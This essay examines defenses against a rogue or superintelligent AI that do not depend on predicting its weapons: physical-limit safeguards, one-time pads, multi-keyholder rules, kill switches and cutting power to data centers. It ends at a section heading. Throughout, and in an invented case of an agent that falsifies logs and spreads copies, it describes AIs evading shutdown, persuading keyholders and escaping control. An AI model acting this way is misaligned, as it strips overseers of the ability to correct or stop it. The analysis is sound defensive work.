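# Defenses that do not depend on foreseeing the attacker's technology

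## What these defenses are and what each one assumes

A vector-agnostic defense is meant to work whatever method an attacker uses. A vector, or attack vector, is the route or mechanism by which an attacker does harm, such as a pathogen, an intrusion into a computer network, or a kind of machine that nobody has built yet. Most defenses work against only one vector. A vaccine, for example, protects against one disease but not against a network intrusion. Some measures, however, seem to work against any vector. A government can switch off computers and the power stations that feed them. It can keep duplicates of essential systems far apart from each other, or maintain isolated refuges where people could survive a catastrophe elsewhere. It can also watch for anyone gathering money, energy or computing power on an unusual scale.

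Much of the current interest in such measures comes from people worried about a misaligned artificial superintelligence. An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its developers or users intend. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) uses "superintelligence" for a still hypothetical system that can rapidly learn to do far better than an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks, except those, like noughts and crosses, that people already do almost perfectly. Such a system could learn to plan and invent far better than people can. The fear is that it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough that one actor can overcome all opposition.

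"Loss of control" is a looser term, with several definitions. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses a strict one, under which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, defines it more broadly as the loss of people's ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the existing definitions and found the same range. The strict definition fits drastic defenses better, because nobody would cut off a country's power just because a chatbot ignored instructions. It also covers two situations that call for different defenses. If regaining control is extremely costly but possible, a government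 can still use a fallback defense, a measure held in reserve in case prevention fails. If it is impossible, all the useful work has to happen beforehand.

### Weapons nobody has thought of

A defense ministry can list only the weapons that people can think of. Nielsen presents this as a paradox: if someone can describe a route to catastrophe in detail today, finding it did not take a superhuman mind. The list therefore leaves out the routes that matter most, which people have not thought of but a superhuman mind might.

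His example of a missing weapon is the atomic bomb, in which two inert lumps of material, each small enough for one person to carry, destroy a city when brought together in the right way. This sounds absurd to anyone who doesn't know the physics. Admiral William Leahy, the US military's chief of staff when the Second World War ended, had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's explosives well, yet he predicted that the bomb would never go off.

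The story shows that well-informed people can miss a weapon a few years, or even months, before it exists, but not how many more such surprises are possible in physics. The paradox makes that hard to find out, because it lets people warn of a threat without describing it. Nielsen grants that asking for details is reasonable. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they made specific claims about which materials would undergo fission and why.

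Some things about an attack may be predictable even if the weapon is not, and the usual argument for this is a comparison with chess engines. Stockfish 17 is a chess program far stronger than any human. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page in the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), points out that a human opponent cannot predict Stockfish's moves, since anyone who could would play at least as well as Stockfish. The opponent can still easily predict that Stockfish will win.

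A person can be confident that Stockfish will beat a human at chess without being able to predict its moves, even though the moves determine the result. That confidence comes from knowing the players' relative strength. People know the rules of chess but not everything that follows from them, so a player who tries to forecast the game move by move will fill in Stockfish's side with the best moves they can find, and will therefore underestimate it every time. When Stockfish makes a move that looks pointless, the sensible inference is that the human has missed its point.

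Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* disputes that this carries over to the world. It calls chess a poor model because battles and elections may be too complex for anyone, however clever, to understand and control fully. That is a fair objection to the claim that a superintelligence would certainly win, but a weaker argument for relying on the list of weapons. An attacker that cannot predict an election can still invent something its victims did not foresee, as the physicists of the 1940s did.

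The comparison also leaves out that both sides in chess start with equal material, which is the feature of the game that matters most to a defender. A competent amateur with a king and queen can beat Stockfish when it has only a king, without foreseeing any of its moves. Skill decides the game only if the stronger player has enough material to use it. Vector-agnostic defenses try to act on an AI's equivalent of material, so they are worth discussing only if people can identify that material and get at it.

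### Anticipation, resilience and three layers of defense

The choice between preparing for particular dangers and preparing for danger in general is much older than this debate. After the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky discussed it in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* (Wildavsky 1979). He contrasted anticipation, which means finding and preventing harms before they happen, with resilience, the capacity "to respond to the unexpected by overcoming difficulties after they occur". He thought a society needed some of each. He argued that people can imagine endlessly more harms than actually arrive, so a society that guards against all of them uses up the resources it would need for the one it missed. It also drives out small producers and leaves safety to a few large organisations, whose uniform response "is likely to be as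 wrong as it is late". He preferred to guard against only the most likely or most dangerous harms and rely on variety to cope with the rest. In energy policy that meant using several sources, because a change in climate might disrupt solar power and an accident might discredit nuclear.

Wildavsky developed the contrast at book length in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He held that resilience is usually the better strategy, though society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Boin, Comfort and Demchak, in *The Rise of Resilience* (2010), credit him with firmly establishing the concept in the social sciences, but add that his book never inspired much empirical work.

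The case for variety still applies to a superintelligence, but the case for learning from mistakes, which is central to Wildavsky's argument, applies only while the mistakes are survivable. A mistake that makes it "impossible to regain control" is not. By his own exception, then, a superintelligent attacker seems to call for anticipation, which nobody can do in detail. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for resilience where the case is strongest, against AI accidents that cost millions or billions of dollars but fall well short of a national catastrophe. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some failures in complex and tightly coupled systems interact in ways that nobody can foresee. A country can learn from accidents like those, and unlike an attacker, an accident does not search for gaps in the defenses.

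Emergency managers use a version of the same idea. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) dates the adoption of "all-hazards" management to the early 1980s. FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021) explains that a flood, a wildfire and a chemical spill differ in speed and extent, but each may oblige a town to evacuate people and open shelters, so planners can write one plan for evacuation and sheltering instead of three. All-hazards planning relies on predicting a disaster's consequences rather than its cause, so it works as long as the next disaster puts the usual demands on a town. FEMA does not rely on this approach completely. The same guide also describes nineteen annexes for specific hazards, including droughts, dam failures, pandemics and cyber incidents.

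A more formal scheme comes from researchers at Oxford. In 2020 Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divided defense into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps a catastrophe that has started from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everybody. The probability p that a given risk causes extinction is then a product:

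p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention, g is the probability that it gets past response given that it got past prevention, and e is the probability that it gets past resilience given that it got past the first two. Halving any of these halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which factor can be halved the most times for a given amount of money, and ignoring the size of the absolute change. Suppose c is 0.2, g is 0.5 and e is 0.1, so p is 0.01. Taking 0.05 off c lowers p to 0.0075, while taking 0.05 off e, which halves it, lowers p to 0.005.

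The formula is true by definition, even if the layers are not independent, but estimates of its factors must account for any dependence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider an AI that kills people to pre-empt interference with its objectives. They class the final stage as an "agency" risk, in which something is deliberately trying to reach everybody and can anticipate survivors' plans. An AI that outwits its developers has shown the ability that would help it against the second and third layers, so learning that it has passed the first should raise one's estimates of g and e. By contrast, evading telescopes does not suggest that an asteroid is more likely to reach people in bunkers.

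This affects whether fallback defenses are worth having. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also point out that a factor close to 1 is often very hard to halve, and that the money is then better spent elsewhere. Someone who believes a superintelligence would win any contest it began will put g and e close to 1 and conclude that everything should go into prevention. Gruetzemacher answers that we can partly change these numbers. If engineers close off the easiest routes to a decisive strategic advantage, recovery that was impossible becomes possible, though with extremely heavy losses. That is plausible for some routes, but nobody has been able to test it against a real superintelligence, and engineers will not have closed routes they don't know about.

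### Four ways to do without a forecast

The measures fall into four groups, according to what takes the place of the forecast.

Some defenses rely on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Drawing on work at RAND, the American policy research institute, Gruetzemacher argues that defenders who can build on such limits need not outsmart a superintelligence. His examples include robots whose hardware obeys only cryptographically authorized commands, and shutdown switches for energy plants that a person has to operate by hand. The limits themselves are reliable, but these defenses also assume, more doubtfully, that the device as built enforces them and that the person at the switch can't be persuaded to do what the attacker wants.

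Other measures take away what the attacker needs. Gruetzemacher lists five such needs, which he calls survival dependencies: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, factories, and the generation and distribution of power. In his view, an AI needs all five to function globally, but some of them may be enough to keep it running in one region. Cutting them off contains the AI, which means it can't act or spread. Neutralizing it, which means removing it so that it does not return when the power does, is a separate task. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that partial shutdowns work only if the AI runs on infrastructure that authorities can reach, and a capable AI may have spread to consumer devices or other places that nobody planned to switch off.

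A third approach makes the target harder to destroy completely, through duplicates, distance, refuges, and practice in living without computers or a power grid. Its success depends on the attacker's reach. Isolated, self-sufficient communities may well escape a danger that travels with people, such as a pandemic. (Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this a "vector risk", using the word more narrowly than security engineers do.) Isolation protects these communities much less against an attacker that is searching for them. Duplicates can also fail together, because one attack can disable ten copies of a control system if they share a software flaw. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

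The last approach is to monitor the resources an attacker would need. Even an attacker with a weapon nobody has imagined presumably has to build it, which takes materials, energy, computing and money. A sudden rise in demand for any of these might show up in records, even if the purpose stays unclear. Monitoring helps only if the attacker needs more resources than it already has, gets them where someone keeps records, and takes long enough for people to act.

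Each defense assumes something about the attacker's needs, reach or visibility, rather than about its weapons. The table lists the assumption behind each one.

| Measure | What the defender takes for granted about the attacker |
|---|---|
| Safeguards based on physical or mathematical limits | It cannot exceed the limit, and finds no easier way around, such as a flaw in the equipment or a gullible key-holder |
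| Switching off data centers and power | It still runs on hardware that authorities can find and switch off, and has no power supply of its own |
| Cutting the internet or disabling electronics | It needs long-distance links, or electronics without special protection, in order to act |
| Duplicating and dispersing essential systems | It cannot strike every copy, and the copies share no flaw it can use |
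| Living without computers, networks or grid power | It does its harm mainly by taking those services away, and does not attack people directly |
| Refuges and isolated populations | It cannot reach them, or does not go looking |
| Detecting unusual acquisition of resources | It needs more than it has, and must get it early and in the open |

Listing what an AI needs in order to run is probably better than listing the weapons it might use. There is no end to the possible weapons, and missing one is enough to lose. What a computer program needs is a short list that people can check today against existing machines. But an AI that could invent an unknown weapon could presumably also invent a way to run on less power or different hardware, and one that had read the defenders' plans might attack the defenses first.

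The guesses in the seven rows also overlap. Suppose an AI had acquired its own generators and chips at a site that no government knew about. Detection would already have failed, and shutting down the public grid would leave the site running while cutting power to the defenders' own hospitals.

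## Safeguards based on physical and mathematical limits

A safeguard that rests on a theorem or a law of physics doesn't require a forecast of the attacker's technology, because every method of breaking it runs into the same limit. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that such safeguards might work well enough against a superintelligence to be worth having. They don't claim that anyone can build a perfect defense.

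The safeguards build on earlier RAND work by Geist and Moon on limits that would bind even a superintelligence, and they use three kinds of limits. Limits of computation exist because some problems take more steps than any computer could carry out. Limits of information exist because reasoning can't extract from a signal what the signal doesn't contain. Limits on manipulating the physical world exist because a machine that has been designed still has to be built, from materials that someone or something has to move.

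Vermeer and Heitzenrater borrow four terms from security engineering to explain how to turn a limit into a safeguard. Primitives are the basic building blocks that come from physics or mathematics, such as a cipher. Protocols are the rules for how primitives work together. Practices are the rules that keep a protocol usable by the people who have to follow it. A threat model is an exact statement of what the attacker can do. A safeguard is secure only relative to a threat model, as a bicycle lock is secure against a thief without tools.

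Nobody knows what a superintelligence could do, but a defender can write a threat model without forecasting its abilities by assuming the worst that the relevant physical or mathematical limit allows. If a safeguard rests on a limit of information, the defender can assume that the attacker has unlimited computing power. If it rests on a limit of computation, the defender has to assume some ceiling on the attacker's computing power, but can set it far above that of any existing machine.

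### Which limits rest on proof

Some of the limits are theorems. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives the example of a random password. An attacker who can only guess needs a known number of guesses on average, and can guess only as fast as their computers allow. A random 128-bit key takes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ guesses on average, or about five trillion years at a billion billion guesses a second. Engineers can also prove that a piece of software meets its specification. Even a superintelligence could not then break the software directly, though it could attack the hardware or anything else the proof relies on.

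Most encryption in use has no such proof. Experts believe it is hard to break, but a sufficiently intelligent AI might find a quick method they have missed. Complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require, is of limited help here. As *10 quick takes about AGI* points out, its results are mainly about methods that solve every instance of a problem, as the instances grow without limit. An attacker needs to break only one particular system, and can use a method that usually works.

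Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do a particular kind of harm. But a defender who gets to choose the program can avoid this limit by choosing one simple enough to prove safe.

Physical limits rest on evidence. Nobody has observed a signal travelling faster than light, but that limit reflects only what people know about physics so far. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) lists real time, physical manipulation and observability among the constraints on a superintelligence, alongside physics, complexity and computability. Several of these look more like practical obstacles than absolute limits. For example, an experiment that takes a month delays any scientist by a month, but a better scientist may need fewer experiments.

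Chaos theory is somewhere in between, since it proves things about equations that only approximate the world. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* uses it to argue that the accuracy of some predictions has a low limit, however intelligent the predictor. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* discusses the example of pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Someone who knew the position to within a nanometre would be out by about a centimetre after ten collisions, and a measurement a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about four collisions. The same essay still concludes that such limits would not stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity. That seems right, because an attacker that can't forecast next month's weather can choose a plan that works in any weather.

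*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* concludes that an AI probably won't break physical or mathematical limits themselves, and is more likely to find an unanticipated way to make the assumptions behind a limit false.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their approach with Alice and Bob, cryptographers' usual names for two people exchanging a message. An AI called AIvan tries to intercept the message. As AIvan gets stronger, Alice and Bob add layers of protection.

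AIvan's first ability is to find stored keys, the secrets that unlock encrypted messages. Alice and Bob therefore move their keys offline, where an intruder on the network can't reach them. But an offline computer gives off faint radio signals as it works, and a nearby receiver can sometimes reconstruct data from them. A Faraday cage, an enclosure of conducting material, blocks those signals.

These two layers protect the keys but not the cipher. A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption the internet has relied on, so Alice and Bob change to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to withstand one. But nobody has proved that these are unbreakable, and a still stronger AIvan might know mathematics that the designers didn't. Finally, Vermeer and Heitzenrater allow AIvan to invent new physics, so Alice and Bob fall back on a one-time pad, an old cipher whose secrecy doesn't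 depend on any problem being hard to solve. They still need the earlier layers, because the pad is a key that AIvan could steal.

Protecting even one message matters because people fighting a rogue AI would have to talk to each other. RAND has run crisis exercises in which participants advised on how to respond to such an AI. In every exercise, they recommended measures that required large-scale coordination with companies, foreign partners and civil society. Participants in one exercise pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications by then, and asked for a separate system that they could trust.

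### How a one-time pad works

A one-time pad is a string of random letters, at least as long as the message, that only the sender and receiver have and that they use only once. Suppose Bob runs a power plant and Alice wants to tell him to STOP. They number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, and their pad begins JCVO. Alice adds each letter of the pad to the matching letter of the message, subtracting 26 whenever the sum is 26 or more.

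| | 1st letter | 2nd letter | 3rd letter | 4th letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | S (18) | T (19) | O (14) | P (15) |
| Pad | J (9) | C (2) | V (21) | O (14) |
| What Alice sends | B (1) | V (21) | J (9) | D (3) |

Bob subtracts the pad and reads STOP. AIvan intercepts BVJD, and it can easily try all 456,976 four-letter pads, but this gets it nowhere. The pad JCVO turns BVJD into STOP, the pad FVBK turns it into WAIT, and every other four-letter message also has exactly one pad that produces it. All the pads are equally likely, because Alice and Bob picked theirs at random. So for any message m, the probability of seeing the intercepted letters c is the same:

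P(c | m) = 1/26⁴

By Bayes' rule, P(m | c) = P(m). If AIvan thought before the interception that Alice had a 70% chance of sending STOP, it should still think so afterwards. More computing power doesn't help, since AIvan can already list every possible message and the ciphertext gives it no reason to prefer one to another. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the general proof in 1949.

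Shannon also showed that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as all the messages it protects combined. Alice and Bob must exchange pads beforehand by some safe route, and each message they send uses one up. A hundred organisations would need 4,950 pads for each pair to have its own. They can't safely use a pad twice, because subtracting one intercepted message from the other cancels out the pad, and the difference between two ordinary texts is often enough to work out both.

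The proof covers only secrecy, and only while the pad is random and stays secret. If AIvan steals the pad or controls the computer Alice types on, it can read the message without breaking the cipher. It might also talk Bob into reading the message aloud. If new physics let AIvan predict the output of the device that generated the pad, the pad wouldn't be random to AIvan, and the proof wouldn't apply.

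The pad also doesn't show that a message came from Alice. Suppose AIvan guesses that she sent STOP and can alter what Bob receives. It changes BVJD to FCDH by moving the four letters forward by 4, 7, 20 and 4 places. Bob subtracts the pad and reads WAIT. AIvan didn't need to know any of the pad in advance. Cryptographers can make such forgeries very unlikely to succeed, even for an attacker with unlimited computing power, by adding an authentication code that uses up more secret key. But that code is a separate primitive with its own proof, and a designer who thought only about secrecy would have left it out.

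### Requiring several people to agree

Persuading someone who holds a key may be much easier than attacking the cipher. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as "side channels", meaning routes that bypass a security protocol. They argue that persuasion is uncertain and that attempting it risks detection. A little evidence that persuasion is uncertain comes from a series of conversations in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined superintelligence and tried to convince a human gatekeeper to let him out. He succeeded in some and failed in others, which suggests that the chance of persuading one person is neither zero nor one, though we can infer little from this about what a real superintelligence could do.

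One remedy is to require authorization from several people. If an attacker persuades each person with probability p, independently of the others, it persuades all k of them with probability pᵏ. When p is 0.2, the attacker's chance of success is 1 in 5 against one person, 1 in 125 against three, and 1 in 3,125 against five. The chance falls much more slowly when the attacker is very persuasive. When p is 0.9, it is still 59% against five people, and twenty-two people are needed to bring it below 10%.

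Shared-secret schemes can enforce the rule mathematically by splitting a password so that no single person can reconstruct it. The one-time pad is a simple example. If one official holds BVJD and another holds JCVO, neither can learn anything about the secret word from their own letters, but together they can recover it as STOP.

Practices matter as much as proofs, because keyholders must also be able to act in a real emergency. If each of three keyholders is reachable 90% of the time, all three are available only 73% of the time. Requiring any three of five keyholders raises this to 99%, but it also lets the attacker choose whom to target. If each keyholder has a 20% chance of giving way, the attacker's chance of success rises from 0.8% to 5.8%. If the attacker tried a hundred sites that each required all three of their keyholders, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least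 one site would give way is about 55%.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that the keyholders decide independently. They often have the same employer and training, and may all rely on the same source of information. A forged warning of an incoming missile, or one very good argument, could persuade all of them at once, which engineers would call a common-cause failure. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the attacker finds a way to do this, and that otherwise each person gives way with probability 0.2, as before. The attacker then has a 24% chance of success against one keyholder and 5.8% against three, but even a hundred keyholders can't bring it below 5%. At that point, giving the keyholders separate ways to check whether an emergency is real would help more than adding another person.

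Having several keyholders makes it more likely that someone notices an attack. If each of three people independently has a 0.2 probability of complying, at least one will refuse in more than 99% of attempts. But a refusal exposes the attacker only if the person realizes that something is wrong and reports it. Someone who turns down a plausible request from a supposed colleague may not think about it again.

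### Cost, delay and exposure

One objection to the RAND proposal is that people have already beaten the safeguards it recommends. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran even though the machines that controlled them had no internet connection. It probably reached those machines on removable drives. A Faraday cage does not stop a person from carrying a drive out. Limiting bandwidth, another of the proposed safeguards, works well against the theft of large files, because a terabyte takes about 93 days to pass through a link that carries one megabit a second. But it would not stop an instruction to open a valve, which needs only a few bytes. None of these workarounds violates a physical or mathematical limit, which suggests that the limit is seldom the weakest point of a system. A superintelligence should be at least as good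 as people at finding the weakest point.

Hardening is also slow. Engineers have to re-evaluate a safeguard whenever the system around it changes or they learn that the attacker can do more than they assumed. For something as large as a power grid, this may take years. If an AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few months, most of the work would still be unfinished.

Defenders also have a lot to guard. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and other stockpiles hold chemical and biological agents. Someone could poison a water supply or turn hacked cars into weapons. An AI might not need to defeat most of the safeguards, because killing one percent of the world's population, about 80 million people, might frighten the rest into obeying it. Ciphers also don't protect against a weapon built on new science.

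This last objection seems the most serious, because it bears on whether these safeguards are vector-agnostic at all. A safeguard based on a physical or mathematical limit protects only one particular thing, such as a message or a switch, though it does so whatever method the attacker uses. Defenders still have to list the things worth protecting, and they can overlook a target just as they can overlook a weapon. Guarding possible targets does have one large advantage over trying to make every AI safe, which is that the same safeguard works whether the attacking AI is misaligned or is directed by a criminal or a hostile government.

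Vermeer and Heitzenrater concede that perfect containment may never exist. They describe the aim as "not invulnerability, but deliberate cost imposition on an extremely capable adversary". The layers force the attacker to spend more time, computing or energy, and they raise the chance that people notice and can respond. This is a fair answer to the example of Stuxnet, because crossing the air gap seems to have taken the resources of a state and years of preparation, and researchers did eventually find the worm. By then, however, it had probably already wrecked many centrifuges.

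The answer is less convincing on the other two objections. Making an attack take more resources helps only if the increase is large compared with what the attacker has, and nobody knows what a superintelligence would have. Safeguards cause no delay until engineers finish installing them. In *Planning and Preparedness*, a page on the work of its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, RAND itself still asks which practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system. Even a successful delay only postpones the attack, unless the defenders can use the time to, for example, find the computers running the AI and turn them off.

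## Switching off data centers and their power

An AI that runs on today's hardware stops when its computers lose power, however intelligent it is. A program needs a chip to carry out its instructions, and the chip needs electricity and cooling. Defenders can therefore switch an AI off without knowing what it was planning, but they have to know where its computers are and have some way of stopping them.

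### What a running AI depends on

Gruetzemacher's five survival dependencies are data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. Losing some of them would affect an AI much sooner than losing others. A copy stops at once if it loses its data center or electricity. If it loses only its network, it can keep computing but can't reach its other copies or the machines it controls. Losing factories might not matter for years, until chips and generators wore out. Robots matter only to an AI that has to do physical work without people. For now, people do nearly all the maintenance of power stations and data centers, so an AI without robots would have to pay, deceive or threaten them to keep them working.

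Gruetzemacher lists the five roughly in order of how much a shutdown would harm everybody else, from data centers (least) to power (most). Closing data centers also works quickly, so they are the obvious place to start. But a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay on the disks and can run again when the power returns, so someone still has to neutralize the AI.

He also sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 covers anything up to closing a single data center. Class 1 restricts critical infrastructure, for example by closing a cloud region, cutting networks or disabling robots. Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of power and production over a wide area, which would probably harm billions of people by interrupting medicine, food and water. He expects few incidents to call for closing just two or three data centers, because if closing one isn't enough, the AI has probably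 spread to many and the response must be far larger.

The best kind of switch depends on whether the AI is resisting. For accidents, such as AI agents that compete for resources faster than people can intervene, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like the ones that halt stock trading when prices plunge. The breakers should be easy to reset, and one that fails should leave the AI disconnected. For an AI that is working against its operators, he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, and would relax none of them until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

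Mark Nitzberg, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that each data-center chip run only while it receives a message from the authorities every minute. If an AI cut the link to the authorities, the chip would stop. To keep it running, the AI would have to forge the message, which a good authentication code could prevent. This is still only an idea. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives controls built into chips its lowest rating for technological readiness, meaning that no working prototypes exist, and gives controls on whole data centers its highest.

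There are many other places to intervene between the chip and the power station. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides them into levels, from hardware and physical infrastructure up to software and communications. Each level has an owner, who has technical control of the switch and may have had no part in developing the AI. The owner can act narrowly or broadly, for example by blocking one internet address or many at the network level, or by disconnecting one chip or an entire data center at the infrastructure level.

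Feldgoise and colleagues recommend matching the action to the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block the criminal's address or account. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, several owners may have to act together. Whoever gives the order then needs to know where the incident is coming from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who can carry out that action, how to contact them, and how to check that it worked. During a fast-moving incident, finding the right person's contact details could take longer than the shutdown.

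### Six steps, and how each can fail

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), lists the possible responses in order of escalation. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the most costly and least precise.

| Step | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
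| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from the network and revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The AI holds passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are already running on other people's computers |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data center's operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
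| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the data center's landlord | Many private companies have to act, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Developers are trying to make the early steps faster. After AI agents escaped their controls and together compromised the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI overhauled its response system. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the company uses an AI to monitor other AIs' written reasoning and is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". This should help with models on OpenAI's own servers but would not affect a copy running on someone else's.

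Colgan and colleagues use an invented case to illustrate how the early steps could fail. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data center. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments that it describes as consulting fees. The developer can't shut it down, because the license gave it no control over the firm's version. Nobody can revoke all the agent's credentials, because it has created new ones and no complete list exists. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong, because the agent has been falsifying the logs.

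These are common-cause failures. The agent causes most of them, so it would be a mistake to multiply their separate probabilities. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI would try to cause all the failures at once, for example by persuading or threatening the people who might order a shutdown, or by compromising the computers that would carry the order.

Colgan and colleagues' main finding is that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently cut an escaped AI's electricity both lawfully and fast enough to stop it. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide on a shutdown, with much less on how to carry it out. The legal obstacles matter most for a moderately dangerous AI like the one in the example. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials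 might quickly disregard them if civilization were at stake. Even then, a data center with its own generator could keep running after its grid power was cut.

### Backup power

When a data center loses its grid connection, batteries or a spinning flywheel instantly take over and keep it running until diesel generators start. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centers running this way, and there have been at least three such events in Virginia since 2024.

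*Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes how data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to their backup systems on July 10, 2024. A surge-protection device on a high-voltage line had failed, and the line's automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect it. This caused six voltage dips within 82 seconds, none longer than a tenth of a second. Many of the data centers are set to disconnect from the grid after repeated disturbances, typically three in a minute, and stay off until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours.

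A second event, on February 17, 2025, was about the same size. The third, on the morning of July 22, 2026, was much larger. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, a mechanical failure took out a power line, and data centers drawing about 3,800 megawatts switched to backup power without warning. That was nearly 4% of the electricity PJM was supplying at the time.

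These events show that data centers can switch to backup power automatically and on a large scale. They don't show how long data centers could hold out against a government, because nobody was trying to stop them and they could have ordered more fuel. Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022) reports up to 48 hours of fuel on site, and Latitude Media's *the data center boom is a diesel generator boom* puts the upper end at 96 hours. Anyone trying to stop a data center by cutting its grid supply would therefore have to block fuel deliveries and wait two to four days. Virginia alone had permitted more than 10,500 data center generators by the end of 2025, with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts, about seven times the load that left the grid in July 2026.

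Somebody inside the building could do it much faster by shutting down the servers or disabling the generators, but they would need some knowledge of the site. Microsoft, for example, keeps a separate tank for each generator, so closing one valve wouldn't stop them all. Michael Vermeer, one of the RAND researchers who proposed safeguards based on physical limits, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable. Unplugging the network cable leaves the AI running but keeps it from acting outside the building while people deal with the generators.

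In July 2026, the United States came close to deliberately cutting data centers off from the grid, to spare households a blackout during a heat wave. An order allowed the grid operator PJM, as a last resort, to have transmission owners disconnect data centers that had backup generation. On July 2, S&P Global reports, PJM warned these customers that they might have to switch to their generators within 15 minutes. It never had to disconnect them, according to ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability organization. The procedure could remove a large load from the grid quickly, but it would not have stopped any AI, because the data centers would have kept computing on their own generators.

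A sudden disconnection also affects everyone else on the grid. When a large load disconnects, power stations briefly produce too much electricity, so frequency and voltage rise, and a large enough rise can damage equipment. On July 22, the first group of data centers to disconnect raised the voltage so much that a second group disconnected too. PJM brought generation back into balance within nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability. A government that cut off a similar load could probably expect a similar result, especially if it warned the grid operator first. It would have to reconnect the sites gradually, since NERC warns that a large load returning too fast also causes problems.

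### How many computers have to go off

Defenders benefit when the computing is in few places. Latitude Media reports that Virginia is thought to host more than a third of the world's hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that cloud companies use. This is only a rough guide to where AI runs, because many of these sites do ordinary cloud computing. Chip production is concentrated too. Barnett and colleagues count dozens of advanced factories, but closing those would not affect chips already in use. They also cite a forecast that AI computing would grow tenfold in about two years, so any list of sites will soon be out of date.

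The sites that can run a model are also much more numerous than those that can train one. Colgan and colleagues say that running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the places where a rogue AI might run are smaller and harder to see than the place that produced it. A rough calculation gives an idea of the difference. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. It takes up one terabyte, which fits into the memory of a single server with eight chips of 192 gigabytes each. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. With 20 trillion tokens, that comes to

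6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, finishing training in 90 days takes about 15,000 chips, nearly 2,000 times as many as running one copy of the model. This ratio varies widely between models. For instance, many use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed to train them but not the space needed to store them.

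Stopping a training run might therefore mean closing one enormous site, but stopping a finished model means finding every server that holds a copy. A server like the one in this example draws around 14 kilowatts, which a small diesel generator can supply, so an AI that had lost all the large sites might keep running on a few servers in basements. Closing the large sites would still weaken it, because it would have much less computing for research, planning or running many operations at once.

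### How quickly the copies could come back

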